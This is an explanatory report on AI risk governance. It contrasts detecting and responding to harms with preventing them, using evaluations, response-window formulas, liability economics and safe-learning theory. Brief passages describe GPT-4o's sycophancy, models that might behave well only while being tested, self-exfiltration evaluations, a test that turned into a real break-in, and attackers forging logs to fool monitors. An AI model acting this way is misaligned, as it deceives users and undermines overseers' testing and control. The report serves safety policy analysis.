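# Which AI harms can be handled by detecting and responding, and which must be prevented before they first occur

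## What does it mean to detect and respond, or to prevent a first occurrence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to harms as different as bad advice from a chatbot and the design of a biological weapon. Developers and governments can either allow a technology into use, watch for trouble and fix what goes wrong, or put protections in place before that kind of harm first occurs. Waiting does little harm if people can notice a mistake and undo it, but otherwise the first mistake may do more harm than anyone would accept.

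A faulty chatbot update is an easy case for detecting and responding. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days, released a partial fix on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then began adding tests for flattery to its release checks.

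Suppose instead that someone engineers a virus to pass easily between people, and releases it. Nobody can undo the release by restoring an earlier version. The virus multiplies in people who don't yet know they carry it, and it may spread beyond the city before a hospital notices anything unusual. That case is hypothetical, but an ordinary flu virus has already spread in a way that could not be reversed. A strain of H1N1 influenza that had vanished from humans in 1957 reappeared in northeast China in May 1977 and spread around the world. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute its return to a laboratory accident, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* treats that explanation as unconfirmed. The strain kept circulating until 2009 (*Antigenic and structural analysis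 of the influenza hemagglutinin lateral patch*).

The chatbot case is an example of **detect and respond**, which means letting an activity go ahead, watching for harm, then stopping it, repairing it and learning from it. The engineered virus calls for **prevention before first occurrence**, which means putting safeguards in place before any harm of that kind has happened.

Detecting and responding to harms takes a good deal of advance work. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a four-stage procedure from cybersecurity to advanced AI models. The developer first works out what might go wrong and who has the authority to act. It then monitors how people use the model and how the model behaves. When something goes wrong, it makes a correction, which can range from blocking one user or capping the number of requests per hour to withdrawing the model altogether. Finally,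 it restores service and uses what it has learned to improve its preparations. The procedure assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. The paper therefore excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer has no practical way to enforce such restrictions on copies it no longer holds.

Prevention can mean a ban, though it often means something milder, such as a condition that a developer must meet before release. In a recent example of the strict version, 38 scientists recommended in December 2024 that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), they reasoned that once the bacteria were spreading and evolving in the wild, antibiotics and other countermeasures could not work on a large enough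 scale and so would avert only a fraction of the damage.

Whether a harm counts as a first occurrence depends on how broadly its kind is defined. Flu pandemics have happened many times, but there is no public record of a pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with an AI system's help. If experience with flu pandemics carries over to that case, less needs to be prevented in advance than the novelty of the technology suggests.

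The same organisation can sensibly use both strategies. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch but expects to discover subtler problems, such as changes of tone, partly through use.

### Evaluations, thresholds and triggers

A preventive rule applies before any harm has occurred, so something else has to trigger it. Scientists could recommend a complete halt to work on mirror bacteria partly because, by most accounts, these organisms offer no substantial benefits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). General-purpose AI models are harder to give up. For example, a model that finds security flaws is as useful to engineers patching them as to criminals exploiting them. Much of AI policy therefore aims to base safeguards on evidence of what a particular model can do.

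The main source of that evidence is the **dangerous-capability evaluation**, a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 proposal by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, shaped much of the current approach. It addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lists nine capabilities to test for, including cyberattack, help with acquiring weapons, and a model's ability to escape its computer and run copies of itself elsewhere.

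An evaluation of this sort usually sets the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network or giving the steps of a laboratory procedure for an expert to grade. Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance with better instructions or some additional training, because a model that fails a casual attempt may succeed with help. Shevlane and colleagues also describe alignment evaluations, a separate group of tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Their working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, so a developer need not wait for evidence of a malicious user.

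To make test results binding, a developer or government needs a **capability threshold**, the level of ability at which a rule takes effect, and an **evaluation trigger**, the rule that requires a developer or government to act on a given result. Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds. OpenAI explains that a model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open unprecedented routes. At High, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it has no plans for release, because such a model might do damage from inside the laboratory. These thresholds may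 change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Five events that "first appearance" can mean

At least five different events could count as the first appearance of the same danger, so the common claim that safeguards should apply when a danger first appears is ambiguous. The table lists these events and illustrates them with cyberattacks.

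| Event | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Component skill | A model succeeds at one part of a dangerous task | It finds a flaw in a program but cannot exploit it |
| Full capability in a test | A model completes the whole dangerous task under controlled conditions | It breaks into a well-defended test network without human help |
| Real attempt or near miss | Someone tries to cause harm, or a system comes close to causing it, and the damage does not follow | A criminal turns a model on a hospital, and the hospital's staff block the attack |
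| First limited harm | An attempt or accident does damage that people can absorb | The hospital cancels a day of appointments |
| First catastrophic harm | The damage passes the point that anyone would accept | Attacks disable hospitals and power supplies across a country |

An evaluation trigger usually takes effect when a test shows the full capability. That can be before any harm occurs, because a well-contained test harms no one. A policy of waiting for incidents starts later, with a real attempt at the earliest. Even a real attempt won't trigger a response if it fails unnoticed or the victim keeps it private, so in practice such a policy often starts with the first limited harm.

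Waiting for incidents therefore relies on a smaller failure happening before a larger one. That may be reasonable for some harms. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, considers misuse of biological and cyber capabilities relatively low-stakes where the developer can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. Waiting seems less reasonable for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful release could cause limited harm for a week or two and then catastrophic harm without a second release.

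A developer can also act before a model reaches the full capability. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying weaker models for early signs of what a larger one would do, and building tests of widely varying difficulty to track progress towards a threshold. Success on a component task is one **early-warning indicator**, a sign that appears before the dangerous capability itself. OpenAI says it took steps to strengthen its biological safeguards in June 2025, while its models were approaching the High threshold. But a model may gain a component skill without ever gaining the dangerous capability, so a rule that acts this early will sometimes require unnecessary safeguards.

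The cyber rules were tested in the summer of 2026. In early August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, although its assessment was still preliminary. About three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation after further tests. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

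We can't credit the evaluation alone with everything OpenAI did that month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, names two developments behind the company's concern: the preliminary evidence about Astra, and a real break-in by a different OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that the test result alone would have caused.

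The Hugging Face break-in also complicates the order of the table, because it happened during an evaluation and a test of capability became a real attack. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly run test of whether a model can spread copies of itself might actually spread them. A trigger at the full-capability stage therefore comes before all harm only if the test environment contains the model.

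A trigger also works only if the test finds the capability. Researchers discovered many months after GPT-3's release that asking the model to reason in steps markedly improved its performance, so an evaluation at release would have understated what it could do. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during the test, which would hide the problem more thoroughly. The trigger also binds only the developer or country that has adopted it. Another developer without one can reach the same capability a few months later and release its model without testing.

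### Learning from error

The best-known argument for acting before any incident comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper deals with outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom observes that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error. With an existential catastrophe, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," and he calls the approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable." He argues instead for foresight and a willingness to pay for preventive action against dangers that nobody has yet seen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI.

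The argument seems sound within its scope. It shows that we cannot learn from the catastrophe itself, but we may still be able to learn from tests, near misses or smaller failures of the same kind, which is why the order of the five events matters so much. The argument does not show that any particular AI system poses an existential risk, or how much prevention is justified when the risk is uncertain.

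Many harms that fall well short of extinction still raise Bostrom's problem in a weaker form. Bostrom classifies harms by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover, and he calls a harm "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. One person's death is terminal in this sense, and so is the genocide of a people. The rest of the world can learn from either, but not in time to help the victims.

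The Cutter vaccine accident of 1955 shows this at a modest scale. Some batches of a new polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus, although the vaccine had passed the required safety tests. About 400,000 people received the company's vaccine within ten days. Dhawan and colleagues recount that cases rose sharply, the recall followed on 27 April, and the accident later reshaped vaccine policy. By most standards this was a good example of detecting and responding, but the accident still left 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead, and later improvements in vaccine safety could not reverse that.

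At a larger scale, the harm can outweigh the value of what we learn from it. Grey and Segerie classify a risk as catastrophic, rather than existential, when it threatens roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Humanity would certainly learn from such an event, but no government would choose to learn that way if it had an alternative.

People may also learn from an error late or not at all, because somebody must first identify the cause and be willing to disclose it. Scientists argued about the origin of the 1977 flu for decades, and Dhawan and colleagues write that the laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–2010, around the time the strain died out. After a military plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the accident only 13 years later.

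How serious the weaker problem is for a given AI harm depends on how much damage one failure can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly it unfolds. A company can safely wait to learn from users that its model flatters them, but it cannot safely wait for a first engineered pandemic. Most of the harms that developers and governments have to decide about fall between these two, and for each one they need to work out which of the five events would still leave enough time to act.

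## What makes a harm safe to leave to detection and response?

An organisation can safely wait for a harm to appear only if it can still limit the damage once it notices the harm. That depends on six properties: how much damage one failure can do, whether people can undo it, how fast it grows, who can see it, whether a working response exists, and whether people can learn anything from one event about the next.

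In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) proposed eight criteria for sorting risks ranging from dams to climate change. The criteria include damage, irreversibility, delay and probability. Probability is not among the six properties used here because it has little bearing on whether a response would work once a harm has begun, though it matters a great deal to how much anyone should spend on preventing the harm.

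**Single-event damage** is the most harm that one failure could plausibly do before anyone stops it. Averages can conceal it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a single day could not plausibly account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, so past totals are a fair guide to future ones. But one pandemic or financial crisis can outweigh everything else in the record. An action by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can also do far more damage than its immediate target suggests. For example, deleting one file does little harm unless a hospital's appointment system depends on it. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for rating the risks of such actions, therefore scores how many things an action touches separately from how much else depends on them.

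Reversibility is the hardest property to judge. A company that deletes a database can restore it from a backup in an afternoon, but many harms are only partly reversible.

The faster a harm grows, the more damage a delayed response allows. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines an episode in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. At that rate, moderators who took a day to act would have let through about 160,000 images.

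Somebody also has to see the harm, and often different people see its cause and its effects. If a chatbot helps a user make a weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what the user did next, while the doctors treating the victims don't know about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. They add that developers, who see most of the early signs, have the least incentive to report them.

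Early detection helps only if a working response exists. Doctors would have no adequate response to mirror bacteria spreading in the wild, and a developer has no response to criminals who already have copies of its open-weight model.

People can learn about the next event from the last one only if the two are sufficiently alike. OpenAI could reuse what it learned from the GPT-4o update because a later model might flatter users in a similar way. But a long quiet record can be misleading. Financial data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that the period became known as "the great moderation", and Taleb and colleagues argue that this record misled people who relied on it before the crash of 2008. Attackers are a further problem because they too learn from failed attacks and change their methods.

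A harm can score badly on one property and still be manageable. For example, a very fast harm may be acceptable if people can easily undo it, and so may an irreversible one if each event is small and its cause is easy to remove.

### What people cannot undo

An **irreversible harm** is one that no feasible measure can undo within the time that matters. Every death in a car crash is irreversible, yet countries allow cars without a guarantee that nobody will die in one. The harm from a fatal crash is bounded, so investigators, courts and engineers can still work to make the next crash less likely. An irreversible harm to a whole society can also destroy or overwhelm the people and institutions that would have learned from it.

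Taleb and colleagues similarly recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis where harm stays local. They reserve strict precaution for harm that spreads and could end in "ruin", a loss from which the system as a whole cannot recover. They also warn against judging each risk of ruin on its own. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined, and after 30,000 times about 95%. These figures assume that the risk stays the same each time, so they would be too high for a developer whose safeguards improve from one release to the next.

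Irreversible losses also differ in whether they keep growing after their source is gone. Deaths are final, but the toll stops rising once someone removes the cause. A long-lasting pollutant can keep doing harm after the factory stops making it, as can a released microbe after the laboratory closes.

Knowledge that has spread does no damage until somebody uses it, and it can become less dangerous with time. A published software flaw is nearly useless to attackers once every user has installed the fix, but a published method for making a virus more contagious stays dangerous until there are effective vaccines or treatments, which may never be developed.

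The loss of an institution is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A country can rebuild a corrupted court system or restore trust in its electoral authority, but that may take decades, and people who lost their rights in the meantime do not get those years back. The classification depends on how long a period one considers.

Most real incidents cause both repairable and irreparable losses. *AURA-Eval* separates the technical question of whether data can be restored from the practical question of whether the consequences can be undone. Gomez and colleagues describe an incident with both kinds of loss. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. A platform can cancel tokens and issue new ones, but it cannot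 make an email address secret again after a criminal has copied it.

Gomez and colleagues propose assessing irreversibility in four layers: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical system, and restoring the state of society. After an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, staff might stop the intrusion, regain control of their machines and reload the records within a week, but patients who missed an urgent operation in that time may never recover.

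Financial losses are usually the easiest to repair. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) classes most financial harm as recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid, but notes that exclusion from the economy can make the harm last longer.

### How long the response window lasts

The **response window** is the time between the start of a harm and the point where its damage becomes unacceptable. A simple model gives its length for a harm that grows by doubling. Suppose the damage starts at L0, which could be a number of infections or a sum of money, and doubles in every period of length D. People take a time Td to detect the harm, and their response takes a further time Tr to stop it growing. By then the damage has reached:

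L0 × 2^((Td + Tr) / D)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. If Lmax is the most damage that anyone would accept, this expression must be no larger than Lmax. Dividing both sides by L0, taking the logarithm to base 2 (which counts doublings) and multiplying by D gives the condition:

Td + Tr ≤ D × log2(Lmax / L0)

The right-hand side is the response window. For example, if L0 is 10 and Lmax is 10,000, the damage can grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. An infection that doubles every 3 days therefore leaves about 30 days to respond, while a self-copying program that doubles every 8.5 seconds leaves about 85 seconds. Health officials might identify an outbreak and isolate patients within a month. People can't organize a response in 85 seconds, so only an automatic one that engineers have built and tested beforehand could stop the program in time.

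A small delay near the end of the window greatly increases the damage. If the health officials responded a week late, the infection would reach more than 50,000 people instead of 10,000. If the response to the program came one minute late, the program would infect more than a million computers, assuming there were that many to infect. In practice, growth slows as potential victims run out, so the formula overstates the damage in the later stages.

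Accepting more damage adds little time. Raising Lmax tenfold adds just over three doublings, or about 10 days for the infection and 28 seconds for the program. Halving the growth rate, by contrast, doubles the whole window. Measures that only slow a harm, such as dividing a computer network into isolated segments, can therefore make it manageable.

Someone also has to choose Lmax, and mathematics cannot settle that choice. Laws offer possible reference points. Gomez and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines serious incidents using a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. A harm that starts at one casualty and keeps doubling would cross the casualty threshold in fewer than six doublings.

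Other harms grow steadily. For these, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, gives a similar rule that the time to detect and react must be shorter than the distance to the limit divided by the speed of drift toward it. If an AI trading agent is $100 million below its limit on risky investments and adds $10 million an hour, its owners have ten hours to detect the drift and react. Doubling that distance would give them twenty.

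Nagaraj and Lee also divide detection time into two parts. A monitor that checks at regular intervals makes its first check, on average, half an interval after the trouble starts. It then has to gather enough further evidence to tell a real problem from noise. If gathering that evidence takes four intervals and the monitor checks hourly, detection takes about four and a half hours. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to wait for more evidence, which uses up more of the response window.

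### Where the formula fails

A harm has no response window if its initial damage already exceeds the limit. Nagaraj and Lee study AI agents that can do something irreversible in one step, such as sending a payment or deleting a company's live database. They prove that monitoring or intervening while the agent is running cannot lower the probability of such an event. Lowering it requires measures taken in advance, such as removing the agent's access to payments.

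Their proof explicitly assumes that reviewers cannot catch the action before it takes effect. That is often untrue. A bank, for example, can hold a payment until a person approves it. *AURA-Eval* rates whether anyone can review or halt an action before it happens. But in one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they checked and could not check everything. At a million sessions a year, about 660 large irreversible transfers still went through. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the problem, so 660 is not an estimate for any real bank.

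The formula also assumes that stopping the cause stops the damage. When the effect comes long after the cause, much of the damage may be unavoidable by the time anyone sees it. Klinke and Renn put such risks in a class named after Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whose warnings nobody believed, and give climate change as an example. They observe that the delay creates a false impression of safety, and that people use the hope of a future remedy as an excuse to do nothing.

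Even a short delay in detection matters when a harm is doubling. If symptoms appear six days after infection and infections double every three days, about four times as many people have caught the disease as have fallen ill. When officials count 10,000 patients and believe they have just reached the limit, about 40,000 people have already been infected.

An adversary can deliberately slow detection. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attacker will choose whatever kind of violation the monitors are worst at detecting. Adding monitors does not solve this if they all read the same activity log, because one forged log will mislead them all. A patient attacker can also prepare in many places and strike them all at once, so the damage is large from the start.

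One partial remedy is to record what an AI agent attempts as well as what it achieves. If security controls block an agent's harmful actions, damage figures stay low even if the agent keeps trying. A log of blocked attempts reveals the danger, but it doesn't help against an attacker who avoids the monitored system.

### Matching harms to strategies

The table sets out common combinations of the six properties.

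| Combination | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Small damage, visible and reversible | An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Detect and respond |
| Irreversible but bounded, with a cause that people can remove | Wrong medical advice from a chatbot kills a patient | Test before release, then detect and respond |
| Fast but reversible, with a response that works automatically | A self-copying program spreads through a company that has good backups | Detect and respond, with automatic shut-offs and isolated network segments already in place |
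| Slow, with each effect too small to notice | Many people gradually lose a skill because they rely on AI | Measure the trend from the outset and agree in advance on a level that requires action |
| Severe damage in a single step | An AI agent can shut down a national power grid | Prevention before first occurrence: remove the ability, or require human approval |
| Society-wide and irreversible, with a window shorter than the response | Someone releases an engineered contagious virus | Prevention before first occurrence |
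| Severe damage that stays hidden until it is too late | An attacker plants flaws in widely used software and waits | Prevention before first occurrence, plus an active search for hidden problems |

Prevention and response overlap in practice. A government that tries to prevent an engineered pandemic should still build hospitals and stockpile masks, because prevention may fail.

Gomez and colleagues combine properties in a similar way for the narrower decision of when to alert authorities before anyone has confirmed harm. They would send an alert if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Poor visibility is therefore a reason to act early. Requiring that harm be likely seems reasonable for an alert about a particular incident, but it would be too demanding as a general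 rule for prevention, because it is hard to show that a harm is likely if it has never happened.

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes a simpler scheme called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. Duseja treats a harm as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what it damaged to an equivalent working state within a period that matters for governance. The scheme then assigns harms to four sets of rules:

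- Ordinary remedies apply to harms from a product that people can repair.
- Strict liability applies to irreversible but local harms, so the responsible company must pay even if it was not careless.
- Systemic irreversible harms call for safeguards built into the technology beforehand.
- Economic policy deals with harms that a product causes by doing its job, such as unemployment from automation.

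Like the table, the Baseline separates a single death from a loss that affects a whole society. It also adds a category for products that work as intended, which is useful because monitoring for malfunctions would not detect job losses caused by automation.

However, the scheme leaves out most of the other properties. An attack that disabled a country's payment system for a week would count as repairable if engineers could fully restore the system, so the Baseline would assign it to ordinary remedies however much damage that week did. Speed of spread counts only towards deciding whether an irreversible harm is systemic. The scheme does not compare the response window with the time a response would take, has no separate category for harms that stay hidden, and does not account for whether one event would help people prevent the next.

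Some of these gaps probably exist because Duseja designed the scheme for misinformation, defamation and job losses. Its built-in safeguards include human oversight, design features that slow users down, and records of where content came from. Those measures make sense against false information but would do little to stop someone from releasing a virus. Strict liability is also limited, because it gives companies a reason to take care in advance only if a court can trace the harm to them and they have enough money to pay for it.

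## When is it worth preventing a harm that has never happened?

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator tells it how. If the threat of having to pay is strong enough, a government can let companies decide how careful to be and leave the courts to handle any harm that results. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) examines when this works by comparing liability, which makes an injurer pay after an accident, with regulation, which sets safety requirements beforehand. The choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

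Knowledge is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a company knows its own product better than a regulator does. A regulator who cannot tell how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that even the best single standard makes low-risk companies take too much care and high-risk companies too little. AI developers know their models better than governments do. But a developer has no accident record for a harm that has never happened, and governments may hold some of the information it needs to judge the risk. A biodefence agency, for example, may know which groups have tried to make a weapon and why they failed. If companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, they will take too little care under liability alone.

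The second factor is ability to pay, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. In Shavell's model, a company that could cause harm h takes only as much care as it would for a harm of:

q × min(h, y)

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause $1 trillion of damage, and there is an even chance that victims would sue. The developer would expect to pay $5 billion, so it would take only the care appropriate to a $5 billion harm, which is 0.5% of the true figure. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that courts can make up for the chance that a company isn't sued by raising damages. A company that pays only half the time should pay double. Raising damages doesn't help if the company couldn't pay even the original sum.

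Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) point out in *Litigation and Regulation* that governments often regulate large, insured firms, so inability to pay cannot be the whole reason for regulation. This is fair for ordinary accidents, but a severe pandemic could cost more than even the largest company owns.

A company can most easily escape a lawsuit when the harm is hard to trace or is spread across many people who each suffer a little. Investigators might never connect an engineered outbreak with the model that helped someone design it. A large enough disaster might also leave no working court to hear the case.

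For a rare catastrophe, administrative cost is the only factor that clearly favours liability over regulation. Courts spend money only after someone is hurt, while a regulator pays its inspectors every year. But this saving is small compared with the possible loss. Inspections that cost $100 million a year would pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss by 0.01 percentage points.

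Shavell proves that regulation alone is best once the chance of a lawsuit or the injurer's assets are low enough. If they are only moderately low, a government does better to use both regulation and liability. It can then set a lower safety standard, because the fear of lawsuits will make the riskier companies exceed it. In a catastrophe, the chance of a lawsuit and the injurer's assets are both likely to be very low compared with the harm, so the case for regulation is strong. This leaves open how strict the rules should be, and whether a regulator should make a developer wait when nobody yet knows if its product is dangerous.

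### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that a simple comparison of average gains and losses can overstate the case for an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but someone who builds on it cannot get the valley back, even if better information later shows that building was a mistake. Economists call this the **irreversibility effect**. When better information is expected, it can make waiting worthwhile even if building looks profitable on average and the decision-maker has no particular dislike of risk.

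Suppose a product can be used for two periods and is worth 10 in each if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing a harmful product causes an overall loss of 150 if the harm is irreversible, or 15 if the company can withdraw the product in time.

Releasing the product now gives a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of the loss. The expected value is 18 − 15 = 3 if the harm is irreversible and 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 if it is reversible. A regulator who waits gives up the first period's gain. If the regulator learns during that period whether the product is safe, it allows the product only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 90% of 10, or 9.

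| Choice | Harm is irreversible | Company can withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 3 | 16.5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth meanwhile | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 7.5 |

Waiting is therefore better than immediate release only if the harm is irreversible and the regulator can learn about it while waiting. If people can learn only by releasing the product, the regulator faces the same gamble one period later, with less to gain. In the irreversible case that gamble is worth 9 − 15 = −6, so a regulator who waited would never take it. Waiting is then worth 0, and immediate release is again the better choice.

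Economists who study AI disagree about which kind of waiting is realistic. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about the risk simply as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. For example, suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take ten years on average to appear. Ten years without one then lower their estimate to about 4%.

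A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the product of three things: the rate at which people currently expect a disaster to occur, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the lasting loss if it could not. If every sector could switch back, the product would be zero and there would be no such reason to delay. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors with the least potential for harm. Under fairly weak conditions, it should speed up only once people are confident that no disaster is coming.

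Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability and exceeds its benefits once a disaster occurs, so faster progress makes it more harmful to be unable to stop using the technology. A short delay also matters less if most of the benefits lie in the future. Both assumptions about damage seem plausible for some kinds of misuse, but the result would not hold for a technology whose safety improved along with its power. They also note that their simple method of subtracting damage from output may not suit existential risk.

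Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption about learning. Gans describes Acemoglu and Lensman's version as "lab learning", because people can discover the harm without using the technology. In his own two-period model, harm comes to light only through use, and wider use makes it more likely that the regulator will notice. If the regulator can reverse adoption, it should allow full use at once as long as the probability of harm is no greater than:

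(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Here b is the benefit per period, d is the damage per period and δ is the weight given to the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its calculation gives a plus.) Suppose the damage is five times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A regulator who ignored learning would accept a probability of harm of up to 20%. One who counted the value of learning would accept up to about 32%, because harm in the first period would let the regulator prevent it in the second.

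Much of this no longer holds if adoption can't be undone. With the same numbers, immediate full use is best only if the probability of harm is below about 12%. Gans finds that a partial release is best somewhat above that level, and that the regulator should allow no release at higher probabilities. A partial release can make sense even if the technology looks harmful on average, because it provides information.

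That argument weakens as the possible loss grows. In the example above, a loss greater than 180 would give immediate release a negative value, so a regulator should refuse it even if release were the only way to learn. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he thinks have precedents in earlier waves of computing.

Regulators can usually learn something before release, but not everything. In the irreversible case, if a test detects a fraction s of harmful products and never rejects a safe one, waiting for the result is worth 9 − 15(1 − s). This exceeds the value of immediate release once s is above 60%. A dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore justify a delay without being perfect, but the developer has to know roughly how often it fails.

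Developers can also learn from a small trial. If a release at one-tenth scale does a tenth of the damage and still reveals whether the harm is real, it is worth 8.4 in the irreversible case, far more than full release. But if the trial can cause the whole loss of 150, as releasing a contagious virus to a few people could, its value falls to −5.1, which is worse than either full release or no release. Staged release therefore suits harms that stay in proportion to the number of users.

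### Learning when some mistakes are final

Economic models weigh a harm against benefits. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with experience, can address the more basic question of whether trial and error works at all when some errors can't be undone. Researchers usually count a program as successful if its average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. A program that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions may do well by that measure, which is acceptable for recommending films but not for performing surgery, where one mistake can kill a patient.

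*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. A program must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the program can't tell in advance which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the program finds out which action was right only after it can no longer switch.

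*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets a program consult a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. The mentor shows the program what to do in the current situation, so it does not have to find out by trying a dangerous action. The goal is to avoid catastrophe over the whole run. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the program must be about 99.999% safe at each step.

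The first result is that, in the worst case, a program that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The second is that the program can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often if, roughly, the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Both results assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. The 2025 paper extends the second result to programs that must also perform a task well, in settings where nobody resets them after a mistake.

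These guarantees compare the program with its mentor, so they offer no protection if the mentor would make the same fatal mistake. They can also take a very long time to become useful. In the 2025 paper, if it takes ten measurements to describe a situation, the program must run about four million times as long to halve the guaranteed average shortfall.

The theorems are about programs, but a government facing an unfamiliar technology has a similar problem, because it also needs a source of knowledge other than the dangerous trial itself. For an engineered virus, virologists who have studied related pathogens can provide some of that knowledge. It is much less clear who could provide it for an AI system with abilities that no person has.

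### The case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against relying on prevention. He contrasted anticipation, which is predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers and recover after they appear. He particularly objected to a rule that nobody may try anything until someone has shown it to be safe. Under such a rule, people never discover which fears were mistaken or which benefits they have missed.

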